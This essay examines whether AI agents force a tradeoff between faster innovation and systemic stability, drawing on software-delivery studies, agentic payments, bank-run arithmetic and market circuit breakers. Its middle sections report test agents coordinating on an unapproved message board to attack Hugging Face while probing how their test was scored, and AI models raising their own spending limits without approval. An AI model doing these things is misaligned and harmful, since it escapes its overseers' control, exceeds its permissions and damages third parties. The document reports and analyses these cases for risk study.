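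Software offers evidence against the tradeoff. DORA, a research group at Google, surveys people who build software about their teams' releases. DORA's *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) groups the answers into throughput and instability. Throughput is the volume and speed of changes, including how often a team releases software and how long a finished change takes to reach users. Instability is how unreliable those changes are, including the share of releases that break something and need an urgent fix. For years, DORA found that the teams with the highest throughput also tended to have the lowest instability.

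One plausible reason is that frequent releases are small, which makes a fault easier to find and undo. Another is that well-run teams are good at both speed and reliability. Only the first gives a reason to expect that a team will become more reliable by speeding up. Suppose a strong team goes from weekly to daily releases and its failure rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, while a weak team goes from monthly to weekly releases and its rate rises from 10 to 12 per cent. Speed made both teams less reliable, but a survey that compares them at one moment would still find that the faster team has the lower failure rate.

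AI has disturbed the pattern. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 per cent fall in throughput and a 7.2 per cent fall in stability. In 2025, when 90 per cent of respondents used AI at work, adoption was associated with higher throughput but, as RedMonk (2025) points out, still with greater instability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) attributes the instability to teams adapting for speed while the systems around them cannot yet manage the faster pace safely.

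DORA's 2026 report is a guide to calculating the return on AI tools, and it draws on the 2025 survey. Its sample calculation assumes that the share of failed changes rises from 5 to 6 per cent after a firm adopts AI, which, according to InfoQ (2026), leads to a downtime loss of $344,000. A firm whose failure rate rose by that much while its releases increased from 1,000 to 1,300 a year would have 78 failures a year instead of 50.

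All of the survey results depend on what people say about their own teams. The same person reports both the AI use and the outcome, so someone who is enthusiastic about AI may be generous about both. People can also misjudge the tools, as early studies of code completion found little or no measurable benefit even though developers liked it. Respondents may not hear about failures that another department dealt with. The link with instability is more convincing than the positive link with throughput, because enthusiasm could produce the throughput result but enthusiasts would have little reason to invent the instability.

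Logs avoid this problem but have others, especially when they come from companies with a product to sell. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* states that the company's own customers completed 21 per cent more tasks and merged 98 per cent more changes with AI, while overall delivery by their organisations stayed flat.

### A company that doubled its changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

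Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The doubling took ten months, and little of it happened when the order went out. How much of the increase AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to start using the tools. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave about 1.14 and 1.18. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect at the usual level of confidence, though these methods may understate gains that grow with use.

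The visible signs of failure hardly changed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. The share that merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. He, Agarwal and colleagues call this essentially flat, but it means the share of abandoned or unfinished work rose by two-thirds. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Checking changed a great deal more. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

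| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

An ordinary revert rate does not prove that the company sped up without harm, because counting undone changes misses security holes, service failures and code that later developers cannot understand. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without records of when each bug arose, nobody can tell whether AI was fixing old faults or creating new ones. The software that reviews the code may also miss the same faults as the software that wrote it. The revert rate would be a poor guide to this correlated behaviour until one of those faults caused trouble.

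The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its gains are probably above average. AI had a small and statistically uncertain effect on output in the company's older code.

### From written code to software people use

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more innovation. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The increase was smaller for measures further removed from writing code.

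| Weekly output per developer | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These totals add separate estimates for code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone, so they were not measured in any single group of developers. Some of the rise in commits could also be due to timing, if people adopt tools when they are busy. To check this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI, and found that they made 23 per cent more commits in the long run. Docker may itself raise productivity, so the researchers treat this figure as an upper limit on the effect of timing. It is far below the 109 per cent rise for agents working alongside a developer.

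Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. With their estimated parameters, and with human effort held constant, a stage that receives X times as much input produces

(0.75X⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much output. Doubling the input raises output by 43 per cent, and even unlimited input raises it by only 59 per cent. Code completion raised the number of lines by 228 per cent. Putting that through the formula five times gives increases of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 per cent for files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. The measured increases were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 per cent. The match is no independent test, because the researchers chose the two parameters to fit these figures. The formula also predicts too little for agents, which do some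 of the later work themselves.

The human stages that delay releases are also where people catch mistakes. The company that moved its reviews to AI removed some of the delay but also gave up some human checking. Whether more mistakes get through as a result depends on how good the AI reviewers are, which neither study measured.

Because a new release is not necessarily a useful product, Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Before coding agents spread, Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month. In April 2026 it gained about 100,000. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months did not rise, and neither did total downloads of new apps on Google's store or of new extensions for its Chrome browser. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79 to 86 per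 cent.

The growing share of unnoticed apps does not quite show, as Demirer and colleagues conclude, that the extra apps failed to match people better with what they wanted. If the number of new apps doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 a month while the share that found an audience fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number that found one would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. The flat totals suggest that such apps mostly took attention from one another, but some users may have got a better app. Useful inventions can also have few users, as a program for fifty specialists would, and the study leaves out software that firms write for themselves. The data clearly show that activity grew far more than use, but not how much innovation there was.

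### Why averages miss rare failures

These data are hard to reconcile with the idea that faster change always makes systems more fragile. Speed was associated with more failures in banking, at least around one crisis, but not in software before AI. The company that doubled its output also saw no clear increase in failures. DORA's respondents report more instability with AI, which DORA attributes to systems that have not caught up. Better tools for testing and release might correct this.

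However, the failures in the software studies are local, such as a release that a team has to fix. A rare collapse of the whole system could outweigh all the average gains and still be absent from the data. Suppose closer coordination among agents adds one percentage point a year to growth but brings a 2 per cent chance each year of a collapse that permanently destroys 40 per cent of output. In the long run, the collapses reduce growth by about 1.02 percentage points a year (0.02 × −ln 0.6), which cancels the gain. Yet a study of 15 years, the length of Beck and colleagues' data, would have a 74 per cent chance of containing no collapse (0.98¹⁵), and researchers would then reasonably report that coordination raised growth and did no harm.

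As with market crashes, only a long quiet record can rule out a rare collapse. For 0.98ⁿ to drop below 5 per cent, n has to be at least

ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3.

To rule out a once-in-fifty-years event at the usual level of confidence, researchers would need 149 years of records without one. Even if the risk were real, there would be a 95 per cent chance of finding no such event in the software company's 28 months of records.

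Researchers can sometimes shorten the wait by pooling data, since 149 firms observed for one year provide 149 years of experience. This works only if the firms fail independently. CrowdStrike's customers did not, because they all received the same file on the same morning, so a quiet year at thousands of them had provided little more evidence than a quiet year at one. Firms whose agents run on one model or use one payment service would have the same problem, and the agents have existed for only a few years.

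## What AI agents now in use have shown

Most of today's AI agents advise people, write software or handle office tasks, and a person usually approves any transfer of money. Only small parts of an autonomous economy exist so far, so there is little direct experience of agents trading with strangers' agents. Somewhat more is known about agents doing research inside AI companies, and there is one well-documented case of agents coordinating against their developer's wishes.

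### How much of an autonomous economy exists

Real shopping assistants mostly stop after the search, whereas the buyer's agent in the hotel example also bargained and paid. Sarah Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England observed in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, that consumers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, while people still made the purchases. Technology firms, payment companies and merchants are working to automate the purchase as well.

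GFTN's *Agentic Commerce*, a session description for a conference in November 2026, dates the first "production-grade" agent transaction on full banking rails (the systems that carry ordinary bank payments) to June 2026. The organiser was promoting a discussion of the subject, so the claim needs some caution. The same description counts at least half a dozen competing protocols for establishing who an agent is, what it may do and how it pays. This fragmentation makes shopping agents harder to build, but it may have the unintended benefit of stopping a fault in one protocol from reaching merchants that use another. Breeden lists fragmentation among the problems that authorities need to avoid. A common standard would make trade between agents easier, but it would also remove any such protection.

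AI agents already make cryptocurrency payments without a person's approval. *Bankansturm in Minuten*, an article in the crypto trade publication BTC-ECHO, cites a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million transactions started by AI systems through x402, a payment protocol from the exchange Coinbase. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models. The article gives no total value, but if the average payment were 10 cents, the total would be about 13.8 million dollars. The mutual fund's program in the 2010 flash crash sold about 300 times that amount in twenty minutes.

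The count also includes an unknown amount of non-commercial traffic. Developers send payments to test their software, and some owners pay themselves to make a service look busy (wash traffic). The 138 million shows that agents can pay at scale, but without a breakdown we can't tell how much they buy.

Mistakes in these payments are unusually hard to undo. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a review of 317 earlier works, explains that a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, has no equivalent of a bank that can cancel a completed transaction. Whoever holds the secret key can spend the money. Pending orders are also public. If an agent places an order to buy a token at up to 1.05 dollars when the price is 1 dollar, another program can buy first, push the price to 1.04, let the agent buy, and then sell at a profit. The race between traders in London worked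 similarly. A thousand agents with the same buying rule would be easier to exploit this way than a thousand people with different habits.

#### Agents in banks and trading firms

Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (June 2026) reported that 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents were actively adopting AI agents. The figure comes from the survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. According to Fintech News, the survey covered 628 financial institutions, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions between October 2025 and January 2026. The answers are self-reported, and with an average of about four respondents per jurisdiction, the survey provides little evidence about any one country.

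"Adopting" can also mean only experimenting. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes the same 52 per cent as already experimenting with agents. Reuters adds that 23 per cent "of them" had reached the stages the survey calls scaling or transforming. The share of respondents well beyond trials is therefore 23 per cent if "them" means all respondents, or 12 per cent if it means only the adopters. The business school also reports that AI of all kinds had so far made financial firms more efficient without changing what business they do, so the survey is better evidence of efficiency gains than of new products.

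Most of this work is also far from the trading that worries regulators. Reuters mentions fraud detection, customer service and back-office tasks. Breeden said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. As of 16 November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, knew of no large-scale use of generative AI, which includes language models, to trade autonomously, according to Infobae. The AI-dominated markets that Kohli and Meng and Chen simulated are therefore still hypothetical.

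However, AI can make investors behave alike without trading for them. Barr pointed out that more and more people take investment advice from chatbots. If a million savers place their own sell orders on the same model's advice, their behaviour is correlated, but a count of trading agents would miss it.

### Research led by AI models

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic based the figures on ratings by its own models, so the results could depend on what those models counted as leading.

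Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling of its pace. The two findings are compatible. Suppose research is a sequence of steps, and AI makes 26 per cent of the work instantaneous. The other 74 per cent still takes as long as before, so the whole process is 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require AI to make half of the work instantaneous. Real gains should be smaller, because Claude needs some time for its share and people need time to check it. The calculation assumes that nobody uses the time saved to try more ideas at once, which might matter more than finishing each one sooner.

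Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run of one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

The people who wrote a paper know its question better than almost anyone, but they may prefer answers that resemble their own. Two cases are also a very small sample. If an agent's result were good enough 77 per cent of the time, two rejections in a row would still happen about once in twenty attempts (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The agents failed after the engineering was done, which suggests that the difficulty lies in what comes after it. This fits the pattern on GitHub, where AI increased the amount of code far more than the number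 of releases.

#### When research speeds up research

AI research differs from most innovation because its product can speed up the next round of research. Suppose better agents make research 10 per cent faster, and this produces agents that add another 10q per cent, then 10q² per cent, and so on. If q is below 1, the total gain is 10/(1 − q) per cent, which is 20 per cent at q = 0.5 and 50 per cent at q = 0.8. If q is 1 or more, the additions never shrink and the acceleration sustains itself. The quantity q plays the same role for improvements as the spreading ratio R does for failures.

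Some steps, such as long experiments, hardly get faster when the agents get better, which lowers q. Discoveries may also become harder to make as the easy ones run out, which would lower it further. Anthropic's 26 per cent does not show what q is, because it measures who led the work and not how much each improvement contributed to the next. One would expect the share of AI-led work to rise whether the loop was about to sustain itself or to level off.

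A model that helps build its successor might also pass on its flaws. If agents trained on a predecessor's work repeat its errors, replacing the old model with a new one would reduce shared errors less than expected. This is only a possibility, but it would directly link faster innovation to correlated failure, a link that the studies of banks and software could not cover.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of coordination. Neither Anthropic's figures nor the study by Kirgis and colleagues compares agents that share their work with the same agents working separately. If the pace of AI research did double next year, it would still be unclear whether more messages between agents had helped or whether each agent had become more capable. Colas and colleagues could separate these two effects in a puzzle game because they changed only what the agents shared. An AI company could run the same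 comparison on its own research agents.

### Messages that nobody had planned for

In early 2026, the people who ran Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left its database exposed. This ordinary security mistake would have been serious on a network for humans too, but it matters more for agents because they may act on what they read. If an intruder can alter a shared database, one false entry could reach every agent that reads it, with the authority of whoever seems to have written it. Xie and colleagues found that claims that looked official spread through teams of agents far more easily than claims that didn't.

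The exposure shows that many agents depended on one poorly protected component, which is a hidden common cause of the kind Perrow described. It is not itself a case of errors passing between agents. Evidence of such a cascade would have to show that agents acted on false entries and then misled other agents.

An incident in July 2026 provides much better evidence of agents influencing one another. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack.

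That is an average of 58 messages or files per agent, and 58 per cent of the agents took part. Linking every pair of 1,200 agents would take 719,400 separate connections, but a single shared board lets any agent read what any other posts. A developer who inspected only the planned connections would have found no links between the agents. The same problem occurred in the AWS outage, when two programs that exchanged no messages interfered with each other through one record.

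It is harder to tell how much of the behaviour the messages caused. METR thought that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was being scored. Because they shared this goal, some might have attacked Hugging Face without hearing from any other agent, which would be correlated behaviour. Others may have joined because they saw that many already had, which would be herding. One could separate the two by giving the same task to agents that really were isolated and counting how many attacked. About 500 agents on the board did not join the attack, so sharing a board did not make every agent act alike.

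The incident also differs from the spread of an honest mistake, because the harm arose from agents pursuing something their developer did not want. The coordination worked in the sense that hundreds of agents combined their efforts, sharing information that presumably helped them towards their goal. This is evidence for the tradeoff claim, since the same board could have helped 1,200 agents search for a new drug. But OpenAI ran all the agents, and they were taking a test, so the case is weak evidence of how agents with different owners would behave in a market.

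Defending against attacks like this could also threaten the economy. Breeden's most immediate concern about AI and financial stability is AI's growing skill at finding security flaws. Defenders need to install patches quickly, because attackers can study a published patch to work out what it fixes. She also warns that patches can themselves interrupt services, and cites the CrowdStrike update. A bank that tests each patch for a week is safer from a faulty update but gives attackers a week to use the flaw. Because the pressure for speed comes from attackers, a bank cannot avoid it by accepting slower innovation.

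### Agents that banks cannot verify

In *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, given in Milan on 16 November, Barr (2026) said that large banks already encounter AI assistants that try to carry out transactions in customers' accounts, according to Infobae. The banks cannot confirm that an assistant is genuine or that the customer agreed. Barr did not name the banks or say how often this happens, so his speech is evidence that the problem exists but does not show how common it is.

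A bank can block agents it cannot identify, but this may mostly affect honest customers. Suppose one in 1,000 requests from agents is fraudulent, and the bank's check stops 99 per cent of fraudulent requests and 1 per cent of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 requests, the bank stops 99 fraudulent and 999 genuine ones, so about ten of every eleven blocked requests are genuine.

Barr wants banks to verify the customer's consent for each action. This would give people a chance to stop a mistake, but it would also sacrifice some of the speed that makes an agent useful. A customer could instead set a spending limit in advance. BTC-ECHO reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested this kind of safeguard on digital wallets from the company Circle, and that nine of the ten AI models they tried could raise their own limits without a person's approval. The test does not show that agents do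 this in ordinary use, but a limit offers little protection if the agent can change it.

PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) quotes a related warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that unauthorised actions by agents could be "difficult or impossible for humans" to override or put right. This depends heavily on the payment system. A bank can sometimes recover a mistaken transfer, but on a blockchain the owner has to ask the recipient to return the money.

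### A bank run in minutes

Barr's warning about bank runs is a forecast. Until now, customers have had to order each transfer. Barr expects that an agent could notice that another bank pays more interest, or that the customer's own bank looks unstable, and move the money immediately. If many customers had similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

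A simple example shows why the same withdrawals can be harmless when slow and fatal when fast. A bank holds 15 billion dollars in cash and can raise another 5 billion an hour by selling assets or borrowing against them. Customers withdraw 40 billion at a steady rate. If they take ten hours, the bank pays out 4 billion an hour and raises more than that. If they take ten minutes, it runs out of cash in under four minutes. When customers withdraw a total of W over a time T, a bank with cash L that can raise b per hour survives if

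T ≥ (W − L)/b,

which is five hours in this case. Faster agents reduce T. Unless the bank can also raise money faster, a run that it would have survived becomes one that closes it. This is the bank's version of the race between faults and repairs.

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology firms, withdrew more than 40 billion dollars on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected them to withdraw about 100 billion more on 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure, which Barr led. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. BTC-ECHO notes that smartphone banking and social media had accelerated the run. People made these decisions, but many were reading the same messages and could act without visiting a branch.

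Agents would remove the remaining human delay, and they could also remove the overnight pause. Regulators had several hours between the first and second waves of withdrawals, which they would not have had if agents had withdrawn all the money in ten minutes on the Thursday afternoon. More time might not have saved the bank, because it had large losses on its bonds and customers had good reason to leave. Even then, the speed of the withdrawals would have affected how orderly the failure was and how far it spread to other banks.

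#### Why it may not happen soon

Six weeks before Barr's speech, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reported that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that agents will soon empty people's bank accounts. Inertia is a strong argument because it limits the share of deposits that agents control. In the example above, agents that control a tenth of the bank's 100 billion dollars in deposits can withdraw at most 10 billion, which is less than the bank's cash, so the bank survives however fast they act. The bank is in danger if agents that respond to the same signal control more than 15 per cent of deposits, or if people see the agents withdraw money and do the same.

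But the habits of ordinary savers may be the wrong guide to the risk of a bank run. Most of the money in Silicon Valley Bank belonged to businesses and was above the deposit insurance limit. A saver whose whole balance is insured has little to fear from a bank failure, so an agent that understood this could leave the money where it was. A company with 50 million dollars in one account could lose a lot, and may well have staff who would set up an agent to watch the bank. A few hundred such companies could start a run even if millions of households left their money in place.

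How agents would respond to bad news is also uncertain. The language models that Anand and colleagues tested never withdrew from a healthy fund, and they disagreed with one another when its condition was middling. Agents like these might calm a run that began with a rumour, but an agent instructed to withdraw whenever a bank's share price falls by a tenth would not. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr also worries about similarity among traders in financial markets who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data. With deposits, however, a shared instruction could be enough to make agents withdraw together, even if every bank customer used a different model. Kohli's savings agents sold together because they shared an instruction.

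Savers would benefit if agents moved deposits in response to a difference in interest rates, the other trigger Barr mentions. A saver with 10,000 dollars who moves from an account paying 0.5 per cent to one paying 4 per cent gains 350 dollars a year. Many people never switch, which gives banks cheap money that they can lend for years. Agents that always switched would make banks compete harder for savers, but each bank's deposits would become less stable, even on ordinary days. This tradeoff between efficiency and stability would support the claim about innovation only if the competition also led banks to develop better products, which nobody has yet been able to test.

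### The record so far

As of mid-November 2026, there is no public record of an economy-wide failure caused by AI agents. The Hugging Face attack and the exposure at Moltbook were serious for those affected, but neither stopped a market or an economy from working.

The warnings have grown stronger all the same. CNA reports that 87 per cent of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report cited AI as an important risk to the financial system. Much of their concern was about cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if those companies earn less than investors expect. A collapse in AI shares could damage the economy even if no AI agent made a purchase, so this figure is a poor measure of concern about agents acting together.

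The lack of a recorded systemic failure is weak evidence of safety because agents have had little opportunity to cause one. They mostly recommend purchases, make tiny payments or do work that a firm can check before relying on it. The record may also miss smaller failures. A bank that cannot tell whether a customer or an agent sent a request cannot count how many withdrawals came from agents during a surge. If agents contributed to a bank run, investigators might know the time and amount of every transfer but not whether a person or an agent decided to make it.

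## Tests of measures that slow or separate agents

The tradeoff is avoidable if some measure makes a system safer without slowing innovation. Engineers and regulators have tried several candidate measures on stock exchanges, software and other complex systems. They rarely measured the effect on innovation, so most of the known drawbacks are delays, price swings or extra work.

### Building from stable parts

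In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon explained the advantage of modularity with a story about two watchmakers. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus builds each watch as a single unit, and if he puts an unfinished one down, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When the phone rings, Hora loses only the unit he is working on.

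Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus then has about one chance in 23,000 of finishing a watch he has started (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes a unit nine times out of ten. If p is the chance of an interruption at each step, a job that needs n undisturbed steps in a row takes an average of

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p

steps, including the wasted ones. This comes to about 2.3 million steps for Tempus. Hora has to complete 111 units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself) at about 10.6 steps each, or roughly 1,170 steps. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. Simon's rougher calculation put the figure at about 4,000. Either way, the same design is both faster and more robust, which is the opposite of a tradeoff.

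Hora's advantage depends on frequent interruptions. Without any, Tempus needs 1,000 steps and Hora needs 1,110, because Hora must also join the units. Tempus is faster if interruptions come less often than about once in 5,000 steps. A firm whose agents rarely fail could make the same comparison, conclude that its internal barriers waste time, and remove them before its first serious failure.

Unlike inventors, the watchmakers also know exactly what they are building. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulated designers trying to improve a product without knowing which of its parts affect one another. When the designers divided the product into too few modules, they searched less and settled early on poor designs. Dividing it into too many was worse, because changes in one module kept disrupting the others and the product stopped improving.

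This can happen, for example, when one team designs a plug, another designs the socket, and each month both change their part's shape to fit the other's latest version. If they start with a round plug and a square socket, a month later they have a square plug and a round socket. They can keep swapping forever, whereas a single team would solve the problem in a month.

Patent data suggest a similar limit. In *Technology as a complex adaptive system* (2001), Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson examined 17,264 American patents and measured each invention's usefulness by its later citations. The most useful inventions tended to combine components that were moderately interdependent. Citations measure usefulness only roughly, and inventors choose what to combine, so this pattern doesn't show what effect imposing modules would have.

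Modularity therefore has the fewest drawbacks when the divisions follow the real dependencies between parts. Such divisions will be hard to arrange among AI agents, because their dependencies change as they find new partners and tools. Barriers also contain only problems that start in one place. In Ilami and Heydari's games, where every agent had the same temptation from the start, separate groups did worst.

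### Halting a market

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost more than 20 per cent in one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if it falls 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The pause is meant to give people time to gather information instead of selling in a panic. Circuit breakers stopped trading once between 1988 and the start of 2020, and then four times in ten days as the pandemic began.

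Five halts are too few to show whether halting helps. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying what happens as a market approaches a halt. It first models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors cannot sell during a halt, which makes shares riskier to hold. Some investors therefore sell before the market reaches the threshold, and the price has to fall to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. Traders call this the magnet effect.

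A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how strongly the prospect of a halt can push prices towards the threshold that triggers it. Suppose investors would accept a price 2 per cent lower to avoid a certain halt, and each fall of 1 per cent makes a halt 20 percentage points more likely. An initial fall of 1 per cent then causes a further fall of 0.4 per cent, which causes another of 0.16 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 1.67 per cent. If the halt were long enough for investors to give up 5 per cent to avoid it, each fall would cause another of the same size, and nothing in this calculation would stop the price before it reached the threshold. Longer halts should therefore push prices towards the threshold more strongly.

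Chen and colleagues tested their model on trades from 2013 to 2020 in the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the business school where Chen teaches, as the market neared a threshold, prices swung more, large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading increased. The swings also grew faster the closer the market came. These results fit the model, but a market gets that close only on a terrible day, when prices would swing widely anyway, so the comparison can't completely separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the bad news.

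In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both thresholds on 4 and 7 January, two of the first four trading days. Each time, it fell to the second threshold within minutes of reopening after the first halt, and the authorities then dropped the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news and contributed to volatility. Two days are a small sample, but such rapid falls after reopening are what one would expect if investors feared being unable to sell until the next morning.

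Chen blames thresholds that are too tight for the market's normal swings. If daily price changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent and follow a normal distribution, a 5 per cent fall is only two standard deviations, and the market would close down by at least that much on about six days a year. In a market with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, a 7 per cent fall is seven standard deviations. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution implies, but the first market would still halt far more often.

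One safety rule can make another more likely to take effect. Some exchanges limit how far a single share's price may move in a day, and prices can be drawn towards those limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that, by one measure, the pull of individual shares' upper limits became six times as strong when the market index was within 3 per cent of triggering a market-wide halt. The result comes from a small group of shares. If it holds more widely, a regulator that adds a market-wide stop to the stops firms already use could make both more likely to take effect.

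American money-market funds had a similar problem in March 2020. Their rules allowed a fund to suspend withdrawals or charge a fee once its most easily sold assets fell below 30 per cent of the total. Lei Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that investors withdrew more from funds closer to that threshold, and the SEC later removed the link between the threshold and these restrictions. A bank that announced a similar limit to stop a run by AI agents might start one, because agents can check every second how close the bank is to the threshold.

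One remedy is to halt trading when there are signs that the market has stopped working, rather than when prices fall. Chen saw no obvious signs of such a breakdown in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have managed without the halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* argues from theory that a halt triggered by volatility would have fewer side effects than one triggered by a price level. The five-second halt of 2010 also responded to an immediate imbalance of orders rather than the day's losses, so investors had little chance to sell ahead of it.

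### Trading in batches

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes frequent batch auctions, which would slow trading throughout the day rather than halt it in an emergency. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them all as simultaneous, match buyers with sellers at a single price, and then repeat the process.

Under this system, a trader who is 10 microseconds faster than a rival benefits only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before an auction. With auctions every tenth of a second, that happens to one piece of news in 10,000. Even then, several fast traders usually have to outbid one another for the same bargain, so the slow seller receives most of the profit that the winner of a race would have kept.

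Budish and colleagues supported their proposal with data on the E-mini and the main fund that tracks the same index. As firms spent heavily on speed, the median duration of brief gaps between the two prices fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed. If batch auctions ended the races to exploit such gaps, they could remove much of the cost that Aquilina and colleagues measured in London, which was about 17 per cent of the cost of trading immediately. This estimate of the possible benefit does not come from a test of the auctions.

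Taiwan provides the closest thing to a national test of batch trading, though it ended the practice rather than introducing it. Its stock exchange had matched orders in batches for years, most recently every five seconds, and switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. A simple before-and-after comparison is almost useless because world markets were in the middle of the pandemic crash, and all four of that month's American trading halts had come in the previous two weeks.

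Taiwan's taxes are another problem for the comparison. Sellers paid 0.15 per cent on shares they had bought the same day and 0.3 per cent on others. The London races cost other traders about £50 per million pounds of all trading. Races made up 22 per cent of that trading, so this was about £230 per million pounds traded in races. Even the lower Taiwanese rate would take £1,500 per million. Races like London's would therefore seldom have been profitable in Taiwan under either system, so the switch is a weak test of a proposal designed to stop them.

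The right interval between agents' actions depends on the danger. In a market where each error causes two more a minute later, there are 2,047 errors after ten minutes. If the agents could react only once every five minutes, there would be seven, and a person would have time to step in. Auctions every tenth of a second end a race between traders, but they are far too frequent to stop this cascade, because 6,000 of them would take place in those ten minutes.

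Longer intervals also delay useful reactions. A negotiation that takes ten rounds would last 50 minutes instead of 10 minutes. This might hardly matter to a team developing a drug over several years, but it would slow agents that learn from thousands of small trades. The interval should also apply to all agents, because slowing only some traders made the worst outcomes worse in Meng and Chen's simulation.

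### Releasing changes in stages

Software companies often give a new version to a small group of users first and release it more widely if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many users a fault affects but doesn't make faults less likely. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1 per cent of machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company later said it would release such files in stages.

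The drawback of staging is that everyone else gets the update later. Suppose the first stage lasts an hour, and an attack that the update would have stopped reaches ten machines in that hour. Staging then saves about 8.4 million machines whenever an update is faulty and loses ten whenever it is sound. Counted in machines, it is worthwhile unless fewer than one update in about 840,000 is faulty. A stolen database can be much worse than a crashed computer, which makes the comparison closer. Even if each attack did 1,000 times as much harm as a crash, staging would still be worthwhile if one update in 800 was faulty.

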